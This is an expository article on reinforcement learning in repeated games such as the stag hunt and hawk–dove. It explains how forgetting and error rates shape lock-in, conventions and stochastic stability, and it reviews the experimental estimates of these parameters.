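# Reinforcement learning with forgetting and errors in repeated games

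## The learning rule, the games and what counts as an outcome

In game theory, reinforcement learning is a family of models in which players tend to repeat actions that have been rewarded. Each player keeps a weight for every available action. When an action earns a payoff, its weight increases, and the player chooses actions with more weight more often. Economists use these models to describe how people play laboratory games, and philosophers use them to study how a convention could arise among individuals who never agreed on one.

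A game consists of a list of players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same players, or members of one population, play the game repeatedly. In textbook theory, players' strategies may depend on everything that has happened so far, so they can plan, threaten and retaliate. For a reinforcement learner, the past affects the next choice only through the weights.

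The player also needs no beliefs about the others. Skyrms and Pemantle (2004), in *Learning to Network*, distinguish reinforcement learning from belief learning, in which a player predicts what opponents will do and responds to that prediction. They observe that reinforcement learning does not take a large brain, "or any brain at all". In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulate players that track only the payoffs from their own behaviour. These players never see what a partner earned, and they could follow the rule without knowing that they were in a game.

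### The two equations

Foley and colleagues' model has one equation for choosing and one for learning. Let S be the set of choices available to a player and |S| the number of them. Each choice s has a reinforcement weight w_s. The probability that the player picks s is

Pr(s) = (1 − ε) · w_s / Σw + ε / |S|

where Σw is the sum of the weights on everything in S. The error rate ε is the probability that the player ignores the weights and picks at random. After the payoff arrives, every weight changes to

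w_s′ = (1 − δ) · w_s + π_s

where π_s is the payoff the player has just earned from s, and π_s = 0 for every choice the player did not make. The discount rate δ is the fraction of each weight that the player forgets at every update. Setting both rates to zero leaves the basic form of what the literature calls Roth–Erev learning, after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev.

The same two equations can also describe how players choose partners. S is then the set of other players, and w_s is the weight on visiting player s. In a population of 20 with equal starting weights, a player initially has a 1-in-19 chance of visiting each of the others. Foley and colleagues give every player separate lists of weights for how to act as a host, how to act as a visitor and whom to visit. Payoffs earned as a host or visitor don't change the weights for acting in the other role. Each action starts with a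 weight of 1, so all actions are equally likely at first.

The rate δ discounts only the record of payoffs a player has already received, so a player with a high δ forgets quickly. In the theory of repeated games, "discounting" more commonly means valuing a payoff tomorrow less than the same payoff today. Players who follow these equations do not look ahead, so a high δ does not make them impatient.

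In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms write x for the fraction forgotten, but they use "discount rate" sometimes for x and sometimes for the fraction kept, 1 − x. A high discount rate can therefore mean heavy forgetting in one passage and almost none in another.

### One round by hand

If a player has a weight of 3 on hawk (an aggressive action) and 2 on dove (a yielding one), the weights alone give hawk a probability of 3/5, or 0.6. With δ = ε = 0.01, errors lower this probability to 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01/2 = 0.599.

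If the player picks hawk and earns 1, the hawk weight becomes 0.99 × 3 + 1 = 3.97. Dove earns nothing, so its weight becomes 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The probability of hawk in the next round is then 0.99 × 3.97/5.95 + 0.005, or about 0.666.

Now suppose the player picks hawk and earns 0, because the partner was aggressive too. The weights become 2.97 and 1.98, but their ratio is unchanged, so hawk still has a probability of 0.599. Earning 0 from an action therefore doesn't make that action less likely. Dove becomes more likely relative to hawk only in rounds when the player picks dove and earns something.

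The zero point of the payoffs therefore matters, unlike in ordinary equilibrium analysis, where adding 1 to every payoff in a game doesn't change its equilibria. With that change, the learner in the example would earn 1 from the fight and then play hawk with probability 0.666. Negative payoffs are worse, because they can push a weight below zero, and the ratio then no longer makes sense as a probability. Pemantle and Skyrms mention one solution, a logistic response rule, in which the chance of a choice is proportional to exp(b·w_s) for some constant b. Foley and colleagues keep the simple ratio and scale their payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

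The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. A player with weights of 300 on hawk and 200 on dove also starts with a 0.599 probability of playing hawk, but a payoff of 1 for hawk raises that probability only to 0.600. A modeller therefore has to choose starting weights as well as δ and ε, and has to take the payoffs into account when choosing the weights.

### Three games

Three small games recur in this literature. The table gives a player's own payoff in each. All three are symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the partner's payoff.

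| Own action, partner's action | Pure coordination | Stag hunt (A = stag, B = hare) | Hawk–dove (A = hawk, B = dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A | 0 | 0.75 | x |
| B, B | 1 | 0.75 | y |

In hawk–dove, x and y are numbers with 0 < x < y < 1.

The usual tool for analysing such games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A strategy may be pure (always the same action) or mixed (a random choice with fixed probabilities). Each of these games has two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium. This is one reason to study learning, since equilibrium theory can rule out some strategies but does not determine which of the remaining equilibria people will play, as Robin Pemantle remarks in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

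Pure coordination is the simplest case. Two people need to choose the same action, such as driving on the same side of the road. Both ways of matching are equilibria, and they give the same payoffs.

In the stag hunt, both players do better if they both hunt stag than if they both hunt hare, but hunting stag is riskier. Two stag hunters get 1 each, while a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare gets nothing. A hare hunter gets 0.75 regardless. Hunting stag is therefore better only if the partner will hunt stag with probability above three quarters. Skyrms and Pemantle point out that in a large population split evenly between the two types and meeting at random, stag hunters average 0.50 and hare hunters 0.75.

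Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. In a game like this, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player loses more by switching when the partner does not. A player loses 0.75 by switching from hare to stag and 0.25 by switching from stag to hare. (Pemantle's survey reverses the general inequality, which would make stag risk-dominant in its own example.) Pemantle and Skyrms also study a three-player version, in which a stag hunter gets 4 if all three hunt stag and 0 otherwise, and a hare hunter always gets 3.

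Hawk–dove, also known as chicken or the snowdrift game, is a game of conflict. A player does best by playing hawk against a dove and worst by playing hawk against a hawk. Unlike in the other two games, the players choose different actions in the pure equilibria, with one playing hawk and the other dove.

Biologists often write the payoffs differently. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* uses a prize b and a cost of losing a fight c, with c greater than b. Two hawks then get (b − c)/2 each, which is negative, and two doves get b/2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets b and the dove gets 0. Shifting and rescaling these payoffs so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 gives x = (c − b)/(c + b) and y = c/(c + b). For example, a prize of 2 and a cost of 4 give x = 1/3 and y = 2/3. The rescaling doesn't change the equilibria, and the learning rule can be applied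 to the new payoffs.

In the mixed equilibrium of hawk–dove, each player plays dove with probability x/(1 − y + x), which makes hawk and dove equally good replies. In one of Foley and colleagues' examples, x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, so each player plays dove with probability one third. Both players then play hawk in four encounters out of nine, and each averages 0.33 per encounter. Both would do better if they had a way to settle who yields.

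### Conventions and correlated equilibria

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of convention in 1969. It answers a puzzle from W. V. Quine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about how there can be a convention where nobody could have thought of convening. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that is an equilibrium of a game with more than one equilibrium. People keep to it because they expect others to, and they need no agreement, spoken or tacit. Foley and colleagues start from the economist Peyton Young's later definition of a convention as a pattern that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing".

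The Nash equilibrium is too narrow to describe good conventions in games of conflict. Suppose two hawk–dove players watch a coin. On heads, the first plays hawk and the second dove; on tails, they swap. With x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, each averages 0.6, nearly twice the mixed-equilibrium payoff, and they never both play hawk. Neither gains by deviating, because a player who expects the other to play hawk gets 0.2 from dove and 0 from hawk, while one who expects dove gets 1 from hawk and 0.6 from dove.

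Robert Aumann named this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium in 1974. Formally it is a probability distribution p over combinations of actions. For two players, write a for the action that the cue assigns to one of them, b for the action it assigns to the other, and u for the first player's payoff. The condition is that for every a and every alternative a′,

Σ_b p(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

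and likewise for the other player. In words, someone who knows what the cue assigns to them, and knows how the cue works, cannot gain on average by doing something else. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's cue carries no information about the other's action.

The cue can be a player's role instead of a coin toss, as in Foley and colleagues' model. A player who visits another is the visitor and the other is the host, and players can act differently in each role. In one correlated equilibrium, everyone plays hawk as host and dove as visitor. This is an ownership convention, which the literature calls "bourgeois". The reverse, dove as host and hawk as visitor, is a host–guest convention, usually called "paradoxical". When hosts and visitors have the same payoffs, the two conventions are equally good, and the definition of equilibrium favours neither.

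The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has argued that conventions in general are correlated equilibria. But Lewis, Young and Vanderschraaf all include expectations in their accounts of convention, and reinforcement learners have none. Foley and colleagues say only that their learners produce "convention-like behavior", meaning that everyone follows one of several equally workable patterns and the pattern is self-enforcing. That term seems right, because if a convention requires people to expect conformity from each other, these models contain no conventions, even when play is orderly.

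*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) describes another way for players to reach a correlated equilibrium, if they have beliefs. Each player learns from observation to estimate how the opponent is likely to act, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The result is generally a correlated equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. This argument does not cover learners who form no estimates, but Foley and colleagues find in simulations that such learners often reach a correlated equilibrium too.

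An outcome of such a model is a pattern in the choice probabilities, that is, who plays what in which role and, where players choose their partners, who visits whom. With partner choice, some of the possible patterns in hawk–dove avoid fights partly through who visits whom. Foley and colleagues sort the end states of their runs into four families. A run with errors can only come close to a pattern. For example, with ε = 0.01 and two actions, a player whose weights all sit on one action still picks the other once in 200 choices on average.

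### Where the rule came from

The idea behind the rule is older than game theory. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, trace it to Edward Thorndike's 1898 "law of effect", which holds that choices that have led to good outcomes are more likely to recur. In the 1950s Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller wrote equations for this in which payoffs change the choice probabilities directly. How much a given payoff changes them depends on their current values, not on how much experience the player has had.

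R. Duncan Luce took a different view. Learning, he argued, should act on the strength of a subject's response to each alternative, and the probabilities should follow from the strengths. Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, recounts the argument. Luce's split gives the two equations their shape, one for how weights change and another for how weights turn into choices. In what he called the gamma model, the weight v(i) on action i changes to

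v′(i) = β_i · v(i) + γ_i

where β_i and γ_i may both depend on the payoff. Setting every β_i to 1 − δ, and γ_i to the payoff (or to zero if the player did not choose i), gives the updating equation above.

Richard Herrnstein supplied evidence from animals, including pigeons that pecked one of two keys for food. Under his matching law, the share of an animal's responses that go to an option equals the share of its rewards that come from that option. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* writes this as R₁/(R₁ + R₂) = Rf₁/(Rf₁ + Rf₂), where R is the number of responses to an option and Rf is the number of those responses that were rewarded.

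The matching law is good but not conclusive evidence for the learning rule. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports that animals in most studies undermatch, meaning they choose the better option less often than the law predicts. Matching also describes totals over many trials, so more than one way of learning from trial to trial could produce it.

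Roth and Erev brought the rule into experimental economics, and they credit the biologist Calvin Harley with proposing the same basic model in 1981. They looked at three games in which the standard prediction gives one player nearly everything. People moved towards that prediction within ten rounds in two of the games, but stayed far from it in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it and leave both with nothing. The simple rule reproduced this difference without any change from game to game.

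The 1995 paper already includes forgetting, though Foley and colleagues cite a later paper for it. Roth and Erev multiply every weight by 1 − φ at the end of each round, with φ = 0.001. They also include an error term, which moves a fraction of each payoff from the action that earned it to neighbouring actions, such as a slightly higher or lower demand. This differs from the error term in the choice equation above.

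For a broader test, Erev and Roth (1998) gathered every experiment they could find with at least 100 periods of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added a new one. They predicted play in each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. A one-parameter reinforcement model predicted play better than equilibrium did, and adding forgetting and experimentation improved it further. In a survey of the wider field, Pemantle writes that models tend to fit one experiment and then fail to generalise, but reports one striking success. In a study of decisions by people with Huntington's disease, a Roth–Erev type of model consistently fitted better than its rivals.

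These papers write the forgetting step differently. Foley and colleagues shrink the old weight and add the new payoff at full strength. Roth and Erev add the payoff first and then shrink the total. In the linear rule that Perepelitsa takes from Luce's work, the new weight is μ times the old one plus 1 − μ times the latest response. If actions not chosen contribute zero and choice is in proportion to weights, all three describe the same process with weights on different scales. Multiplying all of Foley and colleagues' weights by 1 − δ gives Roth and Erev's version, and multiplying them by δ instead gives the linear rule, with μ = 1 − δ. The ratios between weights stay the same, so the choices do too. The starting weights must also be rescaled. At δ = 0.01, a starting weight of 1 in the linear rule corresponds to a weight of 100 in Foley and colleagues' version.

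## Setting how fast past payoffs are forgotten

The discount rate δ determines both how long a payoff stays in a player's weights and how far the latest payoff can shift the next choice, so a modeller can't set these separately. Even slight forgetting may also lead a player to end up using only one action, whereas a player who forgets nothing can keep using several indefinitely.

### Steady weight, step size and half-life

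Suppose a player earns the same payoff π in every round, whatever they do. Each round changes the sum of the player's weights, W, to (1 − δ)W + π. The sum stops growing when the amount forgotten, δW, equals the payoff, so it settles at π/δ. With a payoff of 1 and δ = 0.01, it settles at 100, and a player who starts with a weight of 1 on each of two actions needs about 230 rounds to get within 10% of 100. With δ = 0.1, it settles at 10, and the same player needs 20 rounds to get within 10% of that.

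Roth and Erev note that with a forgetting rate of 0.001, a player's total weight climbs to about 1,000 times the average payoff and stays there. Pemantle and Skyrms prove a similar result for a whole group playing a three-person game. With N players and a forgetting rate of δ, each round adds 3N to the group's weights, and their sum approaches 3N/δ exponentially fast.

Once the total is steady, each new payoff makes up a share δ of it. If a player had probability p of choosing an action and does choose it, then, leaving errors aside, the probability becomes

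p′ = (1 − δ) · p + δ

The player has moved a fraction δ of the way towards certainty. This fraction does not depend on the size of the payoff, because multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the steady weight by ten. Without forgetting, the total weight keeps growing, so each payoff moves the player less than the one before.

After k rounds, a payoff retains (1 − δ)^k of its original weight. Its half-life is therefore ln 2 / −ln(1 − δ) rounds.

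| δ | Half-life (rounds) | Steady total weight, payoff 1 | Probability after one rewarded choice, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.6004 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 100 | 0.604 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |

Payoffs in a real game vary, so the total does too. In the hawk–dove example, players at the mixed equilibrium average 0.33 per encounter, so at δ = 0.01 the total fluctuates around 33. If the players learned to avoid fights and averaged 0.6, it would rise towards 60.

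A losing streak leaves a player's choice probabilities unchanged but makes the next payoff shift them more. If a player with a total of 100 earns nothing for 100 rounds, the total falls to 37, so a payoff of 1 then equals 2.7% of the total instead of 1%.

### Pólya's urn and Rubin's theorem

When all payoffs are equal and δ = 0, the learning rule is the same as Pólya's urn, a classic process in probability theory. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each colour corresponds to an action, and the number of balls of that colour to the action's weight. Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, use the urn to analyse a group in which each person visits one other person a day. Every visit pays the visitor 1 and the host nothing, so each person in effect has their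 own urn, with a colour for each of the others.

The proportions in the urn settle down to random values, because the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many times each colour is drawn, not on their order. Starting from one red ball and one blue, the sequences red–red–blue, red–blue–red and blue–red–red each have probability 1/12. After t draws, every number of reds from 0 to t is equally likely, and in the limit so is every proportion between 0 and 1. With more colours, the limit follows a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1, so every mixture is equally likely.

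In one 1,000-round simulation by Skyrms and Pemantle, the visiting probabilities seemed to settle after a few hundred rounds. By then, one person was making more than half of their visits to the same host, although every host was equally good. A strong preference in such a run therefore doesn't show that the preferred option had a higher payoff.

Forgetting changes the outcome. If the past is discounted at all in Pólya's urn, then from some point on every draw has the same colour. Pemantle and Skyrms call this lock-in "trapping". They cite the result as a theorem by H. Rubin, which Davis reported in 1990.

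A small example shows how it happens. A player has weights of 1 on actions A and B, both actions pay 1, and δ = 0.5. The total starts at its steady level of 2 and stays there. If the player picks A, the weight on B halves to 0.5, and the chance of B in the next round is 1/4. After another A it is 1/8, then 1/16. The probability of picking A in every round for ever is therefore

(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) · … ≈ 0.289

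The same holds for B, so in about 58% of runs the player repeats the first choice forever. Without forgetting, the weight on B stays at 1 while the weight on A grows, and the probability of n A's in a row is 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). This falls to zero as n increases, so the player is certain to try B eventually.

The chance of straying shrinks geometrically with forgetting, but only like 1/n without it. The two products behave differently because the chances add up to a finite sum in the first case and an infinite sum in the second.

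In the other 42% of runs, the player still settles on one action eventually. At δ = 0.5, an action the player has just used always has a probability of at least one half in the next round, so after every switch the player has a chance of at least 0.289 of staying with the new action for ever. The player can switch a few times but not indefinitely, and fewer than 2% of runs contain ten or more switches. Skyrms and Pemantle use the same argument for groups in which hosts are also rewarded, where the visits lock into pairs and star shapes.

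Lowering the discount rate makes a run less likely to repeat its first choice for ever. From the same starting weights, about 16% of runs do so at δ = 0.1 and about 2% at δ = 0.01. The remaining runs also lock in, but later, and in groups this can take far longer than any practical simulation.

### What forgetting costs

A player can lock in to the worse action. Suppose that A still pays 1 but B pays only 0.75, with δ = 0.5 and starting weights of 1. The chance of picking B in every round is about 0.256, against 0.289 for A. About a quarter of runs therefore never try A, and the 25% difference in payoff hardly affects the odds. Without forgetting, the weight on B grows roughly as the 0.75th power of the weight on A, so B's share shrinks and the player ends up choosing A nearly always.

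Roth and Erev describe a similar risk in a version of their model that has no forgetting but sets any probability below a cutoff to zero. A player who happens to repeat an inferior action often enough can push every alternative below the cutoff. This cannot happen in their version with local errors.

The usual reasons for including forgetting are good. Skyrms and Pemantle point out that memories fade, and that recent experience may be a better guide than old when circumstances change. Circumstances usually change in a game because the other players are learning too.

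But forgetting helps a player follow a changing environment only if something else, such as an error rate above zero, keeps the alternatives in use. In the example with equal payoffs and δ = 0.1, a player who has picked A 50 times in a row has mostly forgotten B and picks it with a chance of about 1 in 1,900. If A then stops giving a payoff, the weights on A and B shrink at the same rate, so the chance of B stays at about 1 in 1,900 per round.

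The exponential choice rule, which allows negative payoffs, doesn't prevent lock-in either. Skyrms and Pemantle show that if an action has a positive average payoff, repeating it makes the chance of leaving it fall exponentially, even with no forgetting. They leave open whether any realistic and tractable rule can handle both rewards and punishments without lock-in.

### Choices that come with δ

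How players forget depends on the starting weights as well as δ, and it is useful to compare those weights with π/δ. If δ = 0.01 and the payoff is 1, the first payoff makes up about a third of the new total when the starting total is 2, 1% when it is 100, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000.

Low starting weights make learning fast at first and slower later. Roth and Erev want this pattern because psychologists have long observed it in people and animals. They start with a total weight of 10, the same order of magnitude as the payoffs in their games. When they tried 100, early learning was slower, but they noticed no other difference.

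The drawback of low starting weights is that luck in the first few rounds has a large effect. In the two-action example with δ = 0.01, raising the starting weight on each action from 1 to 50 cuts the chance of repeating the first choice forever from 2% to almost zero. A modeller who wants δ alone to determine the speed of learning can set the total starting weight to π/δ.

Very high starting weights can change a study's result. Skyrms and Pemantle simulated stag hunters and hare hunters who learned whom to visit. Each round, each hunter had a 1% chance of switching to whichever type had just done better. With starting weights of 1, everyone was hunting stag after 1,000 rounds in 71% of runs. With starting weights of 1,000, this happened in under 1% of runs, because the stag hunters took too long to find each other.

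The modeler must also decide whether players forget once per round or once per interaction. The two differ whenever some players have more interactions than others. In *Learning to Network*, Skyrms and Pemantle imagine Jane, who visits one person on a day when nine others visit her. They have everyone update at the end of the day, whereas their earlier paper describes discounting after each interaction.

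With δ = 0.1 per day, Jane keeps 90% of her old weights each day. With δ = 0.1 per interaction, she keeps only 35% after a day with ten interactions, while someone with one interaction still keeps 90%. If every day is like this and every interaction pays 1, daily forgetting gives Jane a steady total weight of 100 and the other person 10, so a single visit changes Jane's choice probabilities much less. Forgetting per interaction gives both a total of 10.

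Daily forgetting suits a model in which memories fade with time, and it gives every player the same half-life. Forgetting per interaction makes more sense if new experiences displace old ones. But it makes popular players forget faster, which a modeller could easily mistake for an effect of popularity itself.

The third decision, whether the weights of unused options fade, matters most for lock-in. Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008), in *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, distinguish decay rules, in which every option's weight fades each round, from interference rules, in which an option's weight changes only when the player uses it. Roth–Erev learning with forgetting is a decay rule, but a modeller can turn it into an interference rule by applying 1 − δ only to the chosen action's weight.

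That change removes lock-in. An unused action's weight no longer fades, so the chance of choosing that action doesn't shrink to zero. If A's payoff is 1 and B's is 0.75, the weights approach 1/δ and 0.75/δ. Whatever the value of δ, the player keeps choosing A four times in seven and never settles on it, even though it is the better action.

The change also affects how players respond when an action earns nothing. If a player with weights of 3 on hawk and 2 on dove plays hawk and earns nothing, the interference rule with δ = 0.01 shrinks only the hawk weight, to 2.97, and the probability of hawk falls from 0.6 to 0.598. A modeller who thinks people learn to avoid actions that earn nothing has a reason to prefer the interference rule.

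### Estimates from experiments

Roth and Erev chose δ = 0.001 to show how their models diverge in the very long run, rather than estimating it. Forgetting at this rate would erase only about 1% of a payoff over the ten rounds of their experiments, so laboratory data from such short games may not settle the value of δ.

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, offer better evidence that forgetting matters. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, reanalysed the same 12 games and described the experiments. Between 8 and 25 pairs of people played each game, for 105 to 640 rounds. Only some of them knew the payoffs, and four of the games had no money at stake.

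Error was the mean squared difference between predicted and observed choice proportions, multiplied by 100. Equilibrium play had an error of 3.57, the one-parameter reinforcement rule 1.00, and the three-parameter rule, which adds forgetting and experimentation, 0.59. The drop from 1.00 to 0.59 is large, but it comes from both additions together, so it doesn't show how much forgetting contributes.

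Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, fitted a broader model to part of each of three experimental data sets and used it to predict the rest. They estimated the fraction kept at around 0.8 to 1, or a δ between 0 and 0.2. In their model, players also learn from payoffs they could have earned with other actions. They generally rejected the special case used in this literature on conventions, in which players learn only from payoffs received.

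Yechiam and Busemeyer found much faster forgetting. They had 90 students play three tasks of 200 rounds each, choosing between two buttons with unknown payoffs, and fitted the models to each person's first 100 choices. Under the decay rule, the average fraction kept each round was 0.47 in one task and 0.64 in the other two, which gives half-lives of about 0.9 and 1.6 rounds.

The averages probably describe few students. The standard deviation was 0.4 in every task, whereas estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of only 0.29. Many students must therefore have had estimates near 0 or 1, which would mean they remembered almost nothing or almost everything.

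Skyrms and Pemantle give a range of 0.5 to 0.99 for the fraction kept, citing Erev and Roth, a 2002 study by Busemeyer and Stout, and later work. So δ ranges from 0.01 to 0.5, and the half-life from 69 rounds down to one. Pemantle and Skyrms cite Busemeyer and Stout for the fast-forgetting end of this range. That study used the Bechara (or Iowa) gambling task, in which people learn which decks of cards pay. Yechiam and Busemeyer cite the study as evidence for the best-fitting interference rule, so its estimates may not carry over to a model in which all weights fade.

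Yang, Xie and Wang fitted a model with a changing forgetting parameter to the choices of 504 healthy people, who each made 100 choices on the same task. They also used participants' first choices to set the model's initial preferences, which is sensible given how much starting weights matter.

### How well the data identify forgetting

Yechiam and Busemeyer tested whether δ measures a stable trait by checking whether people who forget quickly in one task also forget quickly in another. Under the decay rule, the correlations between people's estimates in different tasks were close to zero (−0.08, 0.06 and −0.07). Under an interference rule, they were higher but still weak (0.09, 0.18 and 0.20).

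The decay rule fit the choices better, beating a baseline with constant choice probabilities in 55% of the fits, against 42% for the interference rule. But when Yechiam and Busemeyer used a person's estimates from the most variable task to predict their choices in the other two, the interference rule did better than chance for 74% of people and the decay rule for 59%. Estimates from the other two tasks predicted worse than chance under both rules. The interference rule's advantage in prediction therefore comes from only one of the three tasks, and I would not treat it as settled.

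Yechiam and Ert (2007) suggest why the decay rule fits well. They had 48 people choose among three options under four task conditions, and separated predictions based on past payoffs from predictions that merely copied a player's past choices. The decay rule relied more on past choices. When all weights fade, the option a player used last tends to have the most weight, so the rule predicts that players will repeat their choices, as people do. Only reliance on past payoffs was associated with parameters that carried over to other conditions.

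The estimates also depend on seemingly minor details, such as how the model scales payoffs. Yechiam and Busemeyer use an exponential choice rule, under which larger weights make choices more decisive. Slower forgetting builds up larger weights, so the forgetting parameter affects both memory and decisiveness. To separate the two effects, they tried a version that multiplies each payoff by the fraction forgotten. The average fraction kept changed from 0.47, 0.64 and 0.64 to 0.42, 0.43 and 0.78.

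Assumptions about starting values also affect estimates of learning speed. In Sarin and Vahid's model, players always take the action they rate highest, then move that rating a fraction λ of the way towards the payoff they receive. The best single λ for all 12 games was 0.010. Under five other assumptions about the initial ratings, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.120, while the error score ranged only from 0.71 to 0.91. When Sarin and Vahid fitted each game separately, the best λ ranged from 0.004 to 0.979. This λ is a step size in a different model, but estimates of δ have the same problem, because either a low δ or high starting weights can make learning slow.

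No single value of δ has strong empirical support. Pemantle and Skyrms call 0.2 reasonable for individuals and 0.5 steep, though not unheard of. A modeller can try several values between 0.01 and 0.5, running the simulation twice at each value, once with low starting weights and once with a starting total of π/δ. If the outcome changes across those runs, existing estimates of human forgetting are too imprecise to determine which outcome to expect from people.

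## Setting the error rate

Players who forget can permanently stop using an action, but a constant error rate prevents this. Under the choice equation, the player chooses each option in S with probability at least ε/|S| in every round, whatever the weights. With ε = 0.01, a player with 19 possible hosts visits each one on average at least once every 1,900 rounds.

A long enough series of errors can move the players from any pattern of play close to any other, so the process keeps moving between patterns forever. Mathematicians call such a process ergodic, meaning that its chance of being near a given state after a very long time does not depend on where it started.

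Ergodic play can still look settled for a long time. In Foley and colleagues' hawk–dove simulations with error rates of 0.001 and 0.01, the populations were always close to one of the four families of outcomes in the medium run, before the process reached its mathematical limit.

### Stochastic stability

If the process is ergodic, it spends a definite share of its time near each state in the long run. As the error rate ε falls towards zero, this share also goes to zero for some states. Skyrms and Pemantle call the other states stochastically stable.

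Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* made this a standard way to choose between equilibria. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which successful strategies spread and mutations occasionally occur. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models players who reply optimally to incomplete information about past play but occasionally make mistakes. Young found that when mistakes are very rare, the players typically keep to one coordination equilibrium almost all the time.

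The usual method is to count the errors needed to leave each equilibrium. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, give an example with N players, each of whom uses one action per round against everyone else. Two players who both use action 1 get 8 each, and two who both use action 2 get 6 each. If their actions differ, the player using action 1 gets 0 and the player using action 2 gets 4. Everyone plays the best reply to the previous round.

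Action 2 is the best reply once about 40% of the others play it. Errors by 40% of the population can therefore overturn the better convention, while overturning the worse one takes errors by 60%. The probabilities of these two events are roughly of order ε^(0.4N) and ε^(0.6N). As ε falls, the second becomes negligible compared with the first, and the population spends nearly all its time in the worse convention.

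Counting errors can also work for reinforcement learners, which don't compute best replies. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) studied a Bush–Mosteller rule, which makes an action more likely after a payoff above a fixed aspiration level and less likely after a payoff below it. In one of their games, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The aspiration level was 0.5, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfied the players.

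When players started with a 90% chance of cooperating, about 70% of runs without errors ended in mutual cooperation. With errors, the simulations suggested that mutual defection was the only stochastically stable state. If one player defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, that player earns 4 and the other is disappointed, which is enough to lead both away from cooperation. A player who cooperates by mistake during mutual defection earns nothing, and defection becomes more secure, so the players leave mutual defection only if both make a mistake at once.

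These results depend on how the error rates go to zero. In Bergin and Lipman's example, players make errors at rate ε in the worse convention and at the lower rate ε^a in the better one. At a = 2, for instance, players who err once in 100 rounds in the worse convention err once in 10,000 in the better one. If the population is large and a is above 1.5, the prediction reverses and the better convention survives. Bergin and Lipman prove that, with suitably chosen error rates, any long-run prediction of the error-free process can also be approximately right for the process with errors.

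The reversal requires error rates that shrink at different speeds in the two conventions. If players always made half as many errors in one convention as in the other, the same states would remain stochastically stable. But different speeds are plausible when errors represent experimentation, since people who are doing well have little reason to experiment. Anyone who claims that an outcome is stochastically stable should therefore explain what the errors represent.

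The speed of learning can also affect the outcome, even as experimentation dies out. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, applied stochastic stability to Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of each action's value. In this limit, the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether the players learn to cooperate or defect.

### Slips, visits, experiments and logit choice

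Foley and colleagues use the same ε for acting as a host, acting as a visitor and choosing whom to visit. A modeller can give each its own rate, because errors in acting and errors in choosing a partner have different effects. An error in acting makes a player try an action it may have given up. An error in choosing a partner brings together two players who may have stopped meeting. If a population is locked into separate pairs, only this second kind of error can bring members of different pairs together. In one of Skyrms and Pemantle's network models, errors in choosing a partner eliminate large star-shaped groups.

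Papers also define the rate differently. In Izquierdo and colleagues' "trembling hands" model, ε is the probability that players take an action other than the one they chose. In the choice equation here, ε is the probability that a player ignores the weights and picks at random, which still gives the intended action half the time when there are two actions. In that case, a trembling-hands rate of 0.01 equals ε = 0.02 here.

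Skyrms and Pemantle suggest that a player might also add errors on purpose, to avoid getting stuck with an inferior strategy or partner. Computer scientists often do this with an ε-greedy rule, under which the learner picks an action at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the one it rates best. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* lists a low exploration rate among the conditions that help such learners cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

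Slips and experiments may use the same simulation code, but the reasons for choosing a rate differ. Slips might continue at a constant rate forever, whereas a sensible experimenter would stop once the options were familiar. If ε falls to zero quickly enough, lock-in becomes possible again.

The exponential (logit) choice rule, exp(b·w_s), gives every option some chance of being chosen, so it seems to supply errors without a separate ε. Skyrms and Pemantle found lock-in under this rule, but their result depends on weights that keep growing. With forgetting and a payoff of 1, no weight can settle above 1/δ, so with two actions the chance of choosing the less-used one never falls below about 1/(1 + exp(b/δ)).

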